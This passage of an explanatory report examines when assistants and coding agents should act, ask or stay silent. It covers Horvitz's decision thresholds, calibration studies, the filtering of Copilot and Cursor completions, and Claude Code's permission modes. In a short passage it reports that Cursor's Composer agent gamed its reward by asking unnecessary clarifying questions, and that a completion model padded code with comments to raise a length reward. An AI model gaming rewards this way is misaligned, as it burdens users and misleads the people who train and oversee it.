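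Much of this gap seems to come from other differences, such as the kind of work. After adjusting for these, each of the four steps from novice to expert was associated with 9 percent more actions, which compounds to about 41 percent. Experts also succeeded more often than novices. Only 15 percent of novice sessions had verifiable evidence of success, such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33 percent of sessions rated intermediate or higher. Having a software job made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded 34 percent of the time by this measure, compared with 29 percent for everyone else.

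These results need some caution because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. A user who gives precise instructions and corrects the agent looks like an expert, and the session may go well for the same reason. More actions per prompt don't mean fewer approvals, since a user can write one detailed request and still approve all 12 actions. The data suggest that people who know the domain leave the agent less to guess, which should reduce the need for clarifying questions, but it is still unknown whether they want fewer approval prompts.

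Experience with agents is the factor most consistently linked to granting them autonomy. Choudhuri and colleagues' participants were more willing to give up the approval step if they had more experience with AI tools, and Anthropic's logs show a similar pattern in actual use. Risk tolerance was linked at least as strongly in the Microsoft survey, so an agent that set its autonomy only by a user's number of sessions would miss an important difference between people.

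The number of sessions a developer has completed would also be a poor measure of whether she can safely let the agent act without her approval. After 750 sessions she knows the agent's habits well, but she may not recognise a dangerous change to a payment system she has just started working on.

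## LookOut and its predecessors: thresholds for waiting, asking and acting

An agent has to judge whether a developer wants a particular action, however experienced she is with agents. In 1993, Maes and Kozierok's *Learning Interface Agents* described software that made this judgment case by case. The software learned by watching its user, who set how confident it had to be before suggesting an action or taking it. Six years later, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* used decision theory to determine where such thresholds should be.

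### The "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds

Maes and her student Robyn Kozierok built agents that sorted email and answered meeting invitations. Each agent had two thresholds. If its confidence in an action was below the "tell-me" threshold, it stayed silent. If its confidence was between that and the higher "do-it" threshold, it suggested the action. Above the "do-it" threshold, it carried out the action without asking and added it to a report the user could read later. Users set both thresholds for each kind of action, so they could demand more confidence for actions that were harder to reverse.

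*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) explains how the agent calculates its confidence. Suppose a professor receives an invitation from a student to meet on Friday at four. The agent describes the situation using 32 features, which cover the meeting, any conflicting meetings, and her schedule for that day and week. It then compares the situation with every earlier one in its memory. The distance between two situations is a weighted sum of the differences between their features, and features that have predicted her actions well count for more.

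The agent uses only the five closest cases. They might look like this (the distances are illustrative):

| Earlier invitation | Distance | What the professor did |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Accepted |
| B | 4 | Accepted |
| C | 5 | Asked for another time |
| D | 6 | Accepted |
| E | 15 | Accepted |

Each possible action gets a score, which is the sum of 1/distance over the cases in which she took it. Accepting scores 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/15 = 0.82, and asking for another time scores 1/5 = 0.20. The agent therefore predicts that she will accept. Its confidence in this prediction is:

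confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × n/5

Here d₁ is the distance to the closest case with the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of such cases within a maximum distance, which Kozierok and Maes set at 12. d₂ and n₂ are the corresponding values for cases with any other action, and n is the total number of cases within that distance. Case E is too far away to count, so the confidence is (1 − (3/3) / (5/1)) × 4/5 = 0.64.

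If the professor sets the tell-me threshold at 0.3 and the do-it threshold at 0.8, the agent suggests that she accept the invitation. If she lowers the do-it threshold to 0.6, the agent accepts it for her.

The 0.64 measures how closely the earlier cases resemble the new one and how well they agree. It is not a probability, so the agent could be right far more or less often than 64 percent of the time. Kozierok and Maes planned to show users a plot of the agent's past predictions by confidence, with the wrong ones marked. A user who saw that almost all the wrong predictions had a confidence below 0.5 could set her do-it threshold safely above that.

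Kozierok and Maes tested seven agents on several months of simulated meeting requests within a research group. Wrong predictions became much rarer over time, and the agents' confidence in the wrong predictions stayed low. But the researchers had also written the responses the agents were trying to predict, basing them on a fixed set of characteristics for each person. Real people are less consistent, and Kozierok and Maes expected agents to take longer to learn from them.

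The agents also had trouble with ambiguous cases. Fleming and Cohen, in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, give the example of a user who files messages from David in one folder and messages about a hockey pool in another. When David writes about the hockey pool, the two folders score 2.272 and 2.201. The agent's confidence is so low that it would probably do nothing, although the user almost certainly wants the message filed and could choose the folder with one click.

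Fleming and Cohen therefore added a "bother" threshold. When two actions have similar scores, their agent calculates how useful a question would be, taking into account how important the actions are and how often it has recently interrupted the user. If the result is above the threshold, the agent asks. Otherwise it puts the question in a box in the corner of the screen, which the user can open when she likes. A coding agent could do the same when it is unsure which of two functions to change.

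### How LookOut decided what to do

LookOut was an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that turned emails about meetings into calendar appointments. Horvitz used it to show that automation and direct manipulation could work together, in response to the debate between Shneiderman and Maes.

When the user opened a message, a classifier estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule something. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which learns from examples to separate two groups by a weighted sum of features, in this case features of the text. Horvitz first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of which were relevant to scheduling. LookOut then continued to learn from its user by saving a message as another relevant example if she opened her calendar soon after reading it.

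LookOut could then do one of three things:

- **Nothing.** The user carried on working and could still start LookOut herself.
- **Ask.** LookOut asked whether she wanted to see her calendar or make an appointment.
- **Act.** LookOut looked for a date and time in the message, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it couldn't identify a time, it showed her the most relevant day, week or month instead of guessing.

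In manual mode, LookOut acted only when users clicked its icon. They could set the icon to show a red check mark whenever LookOut would have acted in an automated mode, and could hover over it to see what LookOut would have done. This let them safely check whether its actions would have been good ones before relying on it.

LookOut had several automated modes. In the basic one, it opened windows, filled in fields and asked its questions in ordinary dialog boxes. In another, an animated character asked them aloud and recognized answers such as "sure" and "go away". If the user didn't reply, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer for a reply when LookOut calculated that the user was more likely to want help. Horvitz also found that when a message was longer, people needed more time before they were ready for an offer of help, so LookOut waited longer before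 making one.

Even when LookOut acted, the user had to check the appointment and save it. LookOut was therefore proactive mainly in offering unrequested help, and its mistakes did little harm. A coding agent that edits a file or runs a command can use the same calculation, but its mistakes may do far more harm.

### Deriving the action threshold

Horvitz's rule is to act when acting has a higher expected utility than not acting. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the user, here on a scale from 0 to 1. There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the system either takes it or doesn't.

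If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utilities are:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, not wanted)

EU(not act) = p × u(not act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(not act, not wanted)

At the action threshold, p*, the two are equal. Setting them equal and collecting the terms gives:

p* × [u(act, wanted) − u(not act, wanted)] = (1 − p*) × [u(not act, not wanted) − u(act, not wanted)]

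The bracket on the left is the benefit of taking an action that the user wants. The bracket on the right is the harm of taking one that she doesn't want. Solving for p* gives:

p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

Suppose a coding agent has found what looks like a bug in a file the programmer isn't working on, and it has to decide whether to fix it. The following utilities are illustrative:

| | Programmer wants the fix | Programmer doesn't want it |
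|---|---|---|
| Agent fixes the bug | 1 | 0.1 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

The harm is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the benefit is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so p* = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60. The agent should fix the bug only if the probability that she wants the fix is above 60 percent.

A good undo button in the editor would raise the utility of an unwanted fix from 0.1 to 0.8. The harm would fall to 0.2, and p* would fall to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. The agent could then act when it is less certain what she wants, even though it would be no better at guessing.

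### When asking is worth the interruption

Horvitz adds asking as another option with its own two utilities. A question is usually less harmful than an unwanted action, but it is also less convenient than having a wanted action done straight away. Suppose asking is worth 0.85 if the programmer wants the fix and 0.8 if she doesn't. Without undo, the three expected utilities are:

- Wait: 1 − 0.6p
- Ask: 0.8 + 0.05p
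- Act: 0.1 + 0.9p

The agent should wait when p is below about 0.31, ask when it is between about 0.31 and 0.82, and act when it is higher. Waiting and asking are equally good at the lower threshold, and asking and acting are equally good at the upper one. When p is 0.7, for example, waiting is worth 0.58, acting 0.73, and asking with an accept button 0.835.

With undo, acting is worth 0.8 + 0.2p. This is more than asking is worth whenever the probability p is above zero, so the agent no longer has a reason to ask. It should wait when p is below 0.25 and act when p is above 0.25.

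But this assumes that the programmer notices the unwanted fix. If she notices it only half the time, and its utility is 0.8 when she does and 0.1 when she doesn't, its average utility is 0.45. Asking then becomes the best choice again between about 0.31 and 0.70. An undo button is therefore a good substitute for an accept button only if people can see what the agent has changed.

These calculations treat each action on its own, but an agent working on a long task also has to consider how a mistake in one step would affect the steps that depend on it.

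### What a user changes by moving a threshold

LookOut had default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the thresholds for asking and acting directly. Horvitz points out that setting a threshold directly implies a judgment about utilities. Under the formula, a threshold of 0.5 means that an unwanted action is exactly as bad as a missed opportunity, while 0.9 means it is nine times as bad and 0.99 means it is 99 times as bad. Moving a slider from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore changes the judgment much more than moving it from 0.5 to 0.6.

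Raising the threshold for acting makes the assistant ask about some actions it would otherwise have taken, so the user has more prompts to answer. A higher threshold for asking reduces the prompts, but the user misses more help. A programmer who complains about too many approval prompts could lower the threshold for acting if she usually says yes to them, or raise the threshold for asking if she usually says no.

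The best threshold for acting also changes with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold should be higher then. It should be lower when she is in a hurry, because failing to take an action she wants does more harm.

### When the agent's confidence is wrong

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that users want about 70 percent of the actions that the agent rates at 0.7. Unrepresentative training data can easily upset this calibration. Half of LookOut's initial training messages were relevant to scheduling, but the share in a real inbox may be much lower. If a classifier is calibrated for an even mixture and only one in ten of a user's messages is relevant, a message that it scores at 0.60 has about a 0.14 probability of being relevant. Learning from the user's own mail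 could correct this over time.

Language models are often badly overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked each to judge its own patches. GPT-5.2 Codex gave its patches an average 73 percent chance of being correct, but only 35 percent were. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77 percent against an actual 22 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61 percent against 27 percent. Newer models have replaced all three, so the size of the gap may have changed.

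If an agent misjudged what its user wants by as much as GPT-5.2 Codex misjudged its patches, the threshold of 0.60 in the example would not protect her from an unwanted fix. The agent would estimate a probability of 0.73 that she wants the fix, and would make it. At the true probability of 0.35, the fix is worth only about 0.42, while doing nothing is worth 0.79.

Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct if researchers have enough past results. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that converts GPT-5.2 Codex's stated probabilities into observed success rates, which almost eliminated the average error. But the curve couldn't make the estimates more informative. The model gave a correct patch a higher probability than an incorrect one only 58 percent of the time, when guessing would achieve 50 percent. After the correction, most estimates would lie close to the overall success rate of 35 percent.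 They would be accurate on average, but no threshold would reliably separate good patches from bad ones.

Other results are more encouraging. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence was too high to use as a probability, but that it was still useful for ranking cases. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model to make better estimates while it played a text-based game about household tasks. After each attempt, the model received a reward for the confidence *c* it had stated at each step:

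reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The model's average reward is highest when it states the true probability of success, so exaggerating doesn't help. In training of this kind, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mostly learned to predict which tasks it would fail. It was worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task, which an agent would need to do to decide when to stop halfway through.

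All three studies are about whether the agent will succeed, whereas Horvitz's *p* is the probability that the user wants the action. A coding agent needs to estimate both, because it can write a working fix for something the programmer left that way on purpose.

### Where the utilities come from

Few programmers could say whether an unwanted fix is worth 0.1 or 0.3 to them. The difference matters little in the example, where changing the value to 0.3 lowers the threshold only from 0.60 to 0.54. A designer also needs only the ratio of harm to benefit, and so could ask, "How many missed fixes would be as bad as one unwanted fix?" People may still find this hard to answer, and their answers may not match how they react to an actual unwanted fix.

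In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid hand-tuned thresholds. Their agent estimates how much better its decision would be if it knew the user's answer, and asks only if this improvement is greater than the loss from interrupting the user. In the bug example with no undo and a probability of 0.7, the agent's best choice without asking is to act, which is worth 0.73. If it knew what the programmer wanted, it could always do the right thing, which is worth 1. The information is therefore worth 0.27. Interrupting reduces the value by 0.165 on average, so asking is better by 0.105, which is the difference between 0.835 and 0.73 above.

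Dong and colleagues tested this on a guessing game in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing an illness earned 10. With a low penalty per question, their agent scored 14.14, while an agent that asked questions until it reached the best fixed level of confidence scored 11.49. A fixed level is a disadvantage here because it requires as much certainty about an animal as about an illness. Across all tasks and penalties, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 cases.

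The method requires someone to decide what each outcome is worth and how heavily to penalize a question, although the researchers call it parameter-free. They set these utilities themselves for the game. A programmer's codebase has no point system to supply them, so the method makes better use of utilities but doesn't make them easier to obtain.

Users may find it easier to say how much interruption they will put up with. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compared agents that had an interruption budget with an adaptation of Dong and colleagues' method. The budgeted agents earned 3.0 to 4.2 more reward points for the same expected demand on the user's attention. However, the adapted method asked a question when the answer would make the agent sufficiently more certain, not when it would sufficiently improve the outcome. The adaptation therefore lacked the feature that helped most in the guessing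 game, so the result is weak evidence about the original method.

### A typo and a deletion

LookOut offered a single kind of help, so a single set of thresholds was reasonable. A coding agent's actions vary more in harm and benefit. It might correct a typo in a comment or delete a folder that looks unused. Suppose an unwanted correction has a harm of 0.05 and a wanted one has a benefit of 0.2. The threshold for correcting the typo is then 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20. If an unwanted deletion has a harm of 1 and a wanted one has a benefit of only 0.05, the threshold for deleting the folder is 1 / 1.05, or about 0.95. An agent that is 90 percent sure that each action is wanted should correct the typo but not delete the folder. With a single threshold of 0.60, it would do both.

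Maes and Kozierok's separate thresholds for each kind of action solve part of this problem. The agent also has to assess the particular action, because "deleting a file" can mean deleting a temporary file that it created a minute ago or the only copy of a customer database.

*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a controller that does this by making three predictions for each possible action: whether the task will succeed, how much interaction it will require and how likely a critical error is. The controller combines these in a utility function and picks the action that scores highest. Because the predictions are separate, it can reject an action that will probably work but carries a small risk of a critical error. The designers still have to choose how much weight to give that risk.

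Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proactive Service Agents* that some actions shouldn't be part of this trade-off. In their framework, the agent first rules out any action that the user hasn't authorised or that carries too high a risk of severe harm, then compares the value of the remaining options. It keeps a record of permissions that only verified consent can change. If a user accepts 50 edits in a row, the agent has good evidence about her preferences, but that doesn't give it permission to delete anything.

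Requiring the agent to always ask before deleting is better than setting a very high threshold, because the rule doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. With a threshold of 0.95, an overconfident agent will eventually be 96 percent sure and wrong. The rule will cause an occasional unnecessary prompt, but this is a small inconvenience if the list of protected actions is short.

Tang and colleagues also divide LookOut's "act" into assisting, such as preparing a draft that the user may reject, and acting, which means changing something outside the conversation. Most of what LookOut did would count as assisting.

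### Learning what kind of help a user wants

An agent can accurately estimate what a user wants done and still do more or less of it than she wants. Silvia Schiaffino and Analía Amandi studied this problem with calendar agents. In one of their examples, a user schedules a meeting for Saturday, and the agent has information that one participant never attends Saturday meetings. It can warn the user, suggest another date or stay silent. An agent that relies only on confidence will suggest another date if its confidence in that date is high enough. But the user may want only the warning, because she prefers to choose the date herself.

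Schiaffino and Amandi (2004), in *User–interface agent interaction*, surveyed 42 people with varying experience of interface agents. Sixty percent could name situations in which they clearly preferred one kind of assistance. Ten percent didn't mind interruptions at all, 14 percent never tolerated them, and 76 percent accepted them if the matter was important and relevant. Almost half would accept warnings and suggestions but not autonomous actions. Some wanted to set thresholds or choose which types of action to permit.

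Inexperienced users were the most cautious. About seven in ten wanted an agent that stayed in the background until they called it, compared with one in five experts. This fits later evidence that people who have used agents more give them more autonomy, but there were only about ten inexperienced users and five experts, and the experts had also built agents themselves.

Schiaffino and Amandi (2006), in *Polite Personal Agents*, present an algorithm called WATSON, short for "Warning, Action, Suggestion, or Nothing", that learns these preferences. After each interaction, the agent records the situation, what it did, whether it interrupted the user and how he reacted. WATSON then looks for patterns, such as that the user objects when the agent merely leaves a notification about a conflict with a meeting in his office. It gives each pattern a certainty:

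certainty = 0.7 × support + 0.15 × share of evidence in favour − 0.15 × share of evidence against

Support is the share of recorded interactions that fit the pattern. In Schiaffino and Amandi's example, support is 0.6 and all the additional evidence is in favour, so the certainty is 0.42 + 0.15 − 0 = 0.57. This is above their minimum of 0.2, so the agent will interrupt the user next time. If no learned preference fits the situation, the agent relies on its confidence instead.

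In a comparison using 39 sets of calendar interactions, the agent that learned preferences gave the right kind of assistance about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for an agent that relied on confidence alone. The biggest differences came in frequent situations where the user wanted only a warning. Because these situations were familiar, the confidence-only agent had high confidence in its solution and offered more help than the user wanted.

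The result supports the idea that confidence isn't enough, but the test was easy. Schiaffino and Amandi built the interactions from preferences that 12 people had stated in interviews, and used the same preferences to judge the agent's responses. The agent therefore had to recover fairly consistent rules rather than predict how people would behave at work. The score also counts every mistake equally, although 85 percent of the people in the earlier survey tolerated some kinds of mistake less than others, and wrong actions made many of them especially angry. An agent could be right more often and still be worse if its remaining mistakes were unwanted actions instead of unwanted warnings.

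For a coding agent, the approach would work best for choices that come up often, such as whether to explain a failing test or fix it. It would be much less useful for rare and dangerous actions. In Schiaffino and Amandi's example, WATSON ignores any pattern that appears in less than a tenth of the recorded interactions. If a developer had refused twice in a thousand interactions to let a coding agent touch the production database, her wishes would be clear, but an agent with this threshold would learn nothing from the refusals and would fall back on its confidence the third time.

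## Code completion: deciding which suggestions to display

Programmers accept and refuse code completions throughout the day, so an assistant can learn more from these decisions than an agent can from rare refusals. As a programmer types, the assistant shows a possible continuation in grey text, often called ghost text, at the cursor. In Microsoft's editor VS Code, she can press Tab to accept it or Escape to dismiss it. She can also accept just the next word or line, or keep typing.

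This acceptance control takes very little effort to use, because nothing enters the file until the programmer presses a key, and she can refuse without doing anything. But she has to read a suggestion to know whether she wants it. In a study of autocomplete for messages and emails, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) point out that assistants usually show a suggestion whenever the model is confident enough. That rule doesn't account for the effort of switching from typing to reading or the time it takes to decide. A user of the code editor Cursor makes a similar complaint in the forum post *No way to make Tab autocomplete less aggressive/distracting*, saying that any suggestion might be right, "so you check what it's saying", even though most are wrong.

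### Hiding suggestions that programmers would reject

In *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), Hussein Mozannar, Eric Horvitz and two colleagues proposed a filter for GitHub Copilot. It uses telemetry, the data software records about its own use, to predict whether a programmer will accept a suggestion, and hides the ones she will probably reject.

The filter has two stages. When the programmer pauses, a first model predicts whether she would accept a suggestion, using information available before one is generated, such as the code so far and her recent activity. If a rejection looks almost certain, Copilot doesn't generate a suggestion, which saves computing time. Otherwise Copilot generates one, and a second model makes a new prediction that also uses the suggested code. Designers choose how likely a rejection must be before the filter hides a suggestion.

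Mozannar and colleagues tested the filter on records of 535 programmers and 168,000 suggestions. It could have hidden 25 percent of the suggestions Copilot had shown, and programmers had rejected 95 percent of those. The first stage would have prevented Copilot from generating 13 percent of them.

The acceptance rate would have risen by 7.2 percent, which apparently means percentage points. Out of 1,000 suggestions, the filter would hide 250, including about 12 that programmers would have accepted. If they originally accepted 270 of the 1,000 (a number inferred from the other figures), they would now accept 258 of the remaining 750, and the rate would rise from 27 to 34 percent. The filter would therefore hide roughly one in 20 of the suggestions that programmers would have accepted.

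This was a calculation from old records, so it can't show how programmers would have behaved with the filter switched on. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) tested a similar idea in real use over four months. Its filter runs only before generation and relies on signals such as typing speed and movement between files, without reading the code. It suppressed 35 percent of low-value requests to the language model, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4 to 34.2 percent.

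The filter probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If it had removed 35 percent of all suggestions without losing any acceptances, the acceptance rate would have reached only 18.4 / 0.65 = 28.3 percent. Perhaps the suggestions also improved, or the people who kept using the tool were the ones who liked it.

### How Cursor trains its model to stay silent

Cursor's completion feature, Tab, predicts the programmer's next action whenever she types a character or moves the cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains Tab. It notes that even a perfect model sometimes couldn't know what the programmer will do next, and should then show no suggestion.

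One solution is a separate filter. According to Jackson and colleagues, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that Copilot had one, which calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15 percent. Cursor instead built the decision into its Tab model, so that it could use what the model had already learned about code.

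The company used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for what it does and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues describe, Tab receives 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one she doesn't accept and 0 for showing nothing. If she will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is:

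0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so showing it is better than showing nothing. With a 10 percent chance, the expected reward is −0.15, and the suggestion should stay hidden. The rewards imply a display threshold of 25 percent, the same threshold that Horvitz's formula gives for a harm of 0.25 and a benefit of 0.75. Three rejected suggestions cancel out one accepted suggestion. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, because it also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code.

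Tab varies its behaviour partly at random, and training reinforces whatever earned a high reward, so Tab never has to produce an explicit probability. The method only works with data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. In 2025, each round took one and a half to two hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor had plenty of data.

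The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. For the same amount of work, they therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but had fewer to reject. Cursor doesn't publish the old model's acceptance rate, but if it was 25 percent, the number of unaccepted suggestions would have fallen by about 28 percent.

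Cursor has since used live training for its coding agent, Composer. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's account, Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by asking unnecessary clarifying questions instead of making edits. An agent will ask too often if bad edits are penalized and questions are not, so the reward has to include a penalty for interrupting the user, as Horvitz's calculation does.

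### From the cursor to the next edit

Completion tools now also suggest edits away from the cursor. When a programmer renames a function, for example, Copilot's next edit suggestions can propose updating the places that call it. In VS Code, an arrow in the margin points to the proposed edit, and she presses Tab once to go there and again to accept it. These suggestions can take more attention than ghost text because she may have to leave the line she is working on to judge them.

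GitHub first trained the model for this feature on pull requests, which are finished changes that developers submit for review. The model too often did nothing, partly because pull requests don't show the intermediate steps of editing. GitHub then recorded volunteers as they edited code. In 2025 it released three updates and compared each with the previous version by giving the new one to a small share of users. The last column below is calculated from the first two, assuming they are relative changes.

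| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate at which developers hid suggestions | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | about +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | about 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | about −4% |

The April model must have predicted edits better, because it showed more suggestions and developers still accepted a larger share. The May and November results resemble Cursor's: developers saw far fewer suggestions but accepted about the same number. GitHub had designed the May model to make fewer suggestions after developers complained that there were too many.

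Deciding when to hold back a suggestion became harder when Microsoft extended next edit suggestions to cover the whole file. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a separate model that predicts where the next edit should be. Early testers found that it suggested edits on other lines too often, because its training data had too few examples in which the right choice was to stay on the current line. After the team added more of these examples, developers wrote 23 percent more code through next edit suggestions than with the short-range version, but they rejected the distant suggestions more often.

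The team then rewarded the model more the closer its predicted location was to where the programmer's cursor later went. This reduced rejections and further increased the amount of code written. Since September 2026, a single model has produced completions, nearby edits and distant edits. It is now available to paid Copilot users, according to VS Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026).

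That model also has low, medium and high eagerness settings. Steenhoek and Abdullaev define eagerness by how often the model makes suggestions and how large they are. To train it to distinguish the settings, they collected several good responses to each training example and sorted them by how many characters they changed. In their demonstration, a programmer has typed the first line of a class for managing models. On the low setting, Copilot makes five small suggestions and leaves her to choose the methods and checks. On high, it makes three larger ones and adds an error message for removing a model that doesn't exist.

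Someone who wants large suggestions but only rarely has no suitable setting, because eagerness combines frequency and size.

### Why acceptance is a poor target

An assistant can easily achieve a high acceptance rate with suggestions that hardly help. Suppose one suggestion finishes the word "return" and has a 90 percent chance of acceptance. Another adds a check for an empty list, a case the programmer hasn't thought of, and has a 20 percent chance. If the assistant only displays suggestions with at least a 25 percent chance of acceptance, it shows the first and hides the second, although the first saves a few keystrokes and the second could prevent a crash.

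The mistake comes from giving every accepted suggestion the same reward, not from using a threshold. If an accepted check were worth 3 instead of 0.75, its threshold would be 0.25 / 3.25, or about 8 percent, and the assistant would show it. But it is hard to determine how much a suggestion is worth.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues had also warned that using acceptance as a reward could lower the quality of suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters of suggested code that developers accept and don't later delete. A newer completion model raised this measure by 20 percent and the acceptance rate by 12 percent.

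Counting characters can instead reward suggestions that are too long. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning favoured long completions so strongly that the model padded its code with comments, so the company added a penalty for unnecessary ones. Retention is also weak evidence of quality, since users may keep code with a subtle bug because they haven't noticed it. GitHub therefore also runs tests on completed code, has a language model score suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness, and asks its own developers to compare models in their daily work.

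The reward that Duvvur and colleagues used doesn't depend on whether the programmer accepts a suggestion, but it too discourages useful surprises. If the model points to a bug that the programmer would never have found, her cursor's later path may not match the prediction. A model rewarded for predicting what people do anyway will be good at saving them time but less good at catching what they overlook.

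Acceptance also depends on who is using the assistant. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions more often went to developers and projects with a high past acceptance rate, and to people with older versions of the editor, although an older editor doesn't make a suggestion better. A filter trained on such data might show few suggestions to a careful developer who rejects many, and keep showing many to someone who accepts almost anything, even though the second person may need more protection from bad suggestions.

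The training data may also over-represent some groups. Since April 2026, GitHub has trained models on the interactions of individual Copilot subscribers unless they opt out, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. This policy doesn't apply to business and enterprise customers. If their developers work differently, for example because colleagues review everything they write, a model trained mainly on individuals may suit them less well.

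Even a refusal is ambiguous, because a programmer who types past a suggestion may have disliked it or may have been typing too fast to read it. Once a filter hides a suggestion, nobody finds out whether the programmer would have wanted it. Developers could reduce this problem by showing a small random sample of the suggestions the filter would normally hide, then checking whether programmers accept and keep the code and whether it passes its tests. This would distract programmers somewhat, but it would let developers estimate how many useful suggestions the filter removes.

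### The settings programmers get

Programmers can't usually set the display threshold directly. They get a collection of switches that affect when suggestions appear and how noticeable they are.

VS Code's *AI settings reference* lists a setting that turns Copilot's suggestions on or off for each programming language. They are on by default except in plain text, Markdown and the commit message box. Programmers can also set a minimum delay before suggestions appear, which is zero by default. *Better Control over Your Copilot Code Suggestions* (2025) describes similar options for Visual Studio, Microsoft's larger development environment, where programmers can make completions wait for a pause in typing or appear only on request. The code editor Zed has a "subtle" mode that hides predictions until the programmer holds down a key. Zed's *Out-of-your-face AI* explains that some users had found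 the predictions distracting.

| Setting | Available in | What it lets the programmer control |
|---|---|---|
| On or off, for all languages or just one | VS Code | Whether help appears; language is a rough substitute for the task |
| Snooze, in steps of five minutes | VS Code | Interruptions during a spell of concentration |
| Delay, or wait for a pause in typing | VS Code, Visual Studio | Timing |
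| Suggestions only on request | Visual Studio | Whether the assistant may offer help unasked |
| Hide an edit until the programmer opens it | VS Code, Visual Studio, Zed | Visibility |
| Low, medium or high eagerness | Copilot in VS Code | Frequency and size together |

These settings cover timing, frequency and visibility fairly well. A short delay should prevent suggestions from appearing between keystrokes. It won't help much when a programmer stops to think, because Li and colleagues found that these pauses are often much longer than the delay. The snooze button works better for those pauses, but the programmer has to remember to press it.

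The settings give developers little control over suggestions by task or by kind of help. VS Code has a switch for suggestions based on errors the editor has already underlined, but nothing comparable to CodingGenie's six kinds of suggestion. A developer can't use the language switch to get bold suggestions in her tests and cautious ones in her payment code if she writes both in TypeScript. None of the settings depends on how well she knows the code.

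More switches would make the assistant harder to configure. In another post on Cursor's forum, *Help me get inline suggest usable*, a user calls the existing settings a "morass" and says that changing them may have made things worse. GitHub reported in 2025 that it was exploring suggestions that become more or less assertive as a developer accepts, dismisses or ignores them. Developers wouldn't have to adjust the settings themselves, but if the assistant treated every ignored suggestion as a rejection, it could become less assertive just because a developer had been typing quickly.

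## Claude Code: from approving every action to automatic review

A code completion changes the file only if the programmer presses Tab, but a shell command takes effect as soon as it runs. Anthropic's Claude Code therefore used to ask for approval before every file write and every shell command. If a programmer asked it to fix a failing test for a payment form, and the fix took two edits and two test runs, she would have to approve all four actions separately.

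Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) calls the default of asking users to approve actions "purposefully conservative" and acknowledges that it kept them from starting a large task and walking away. The announcement introduced auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

### Modes and rules

Users can switch between permission modes during a session. Anthropic's documentation describes six.

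| Mode | What Claude can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual (the original default) | Read files in the project folder and run read-only commands |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in the project folder |
| Plan | Explore the code and write a plan, but make no edits until the user approves it |
| Auto | Most things, with a classifier reviewing the riskier actions |
| Don't ask | Only what the user has approved in advance; Claude Code refuses the rest |
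| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

The names can mislead. Someone who chooses "accept edits" might not expect it to cover deleting files.

Users can add rules to any mode. An allow rule lets a particular command run without a prompt, an ask rule always produces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command in every mode. Claude Code enforces these rules regardless of what the model does. In auto mode, a user can also type "don't push" into the chat, and the classifier will block pushes. But when a conversation gets long, Claude Code compresses it and may drop that message, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that matters.

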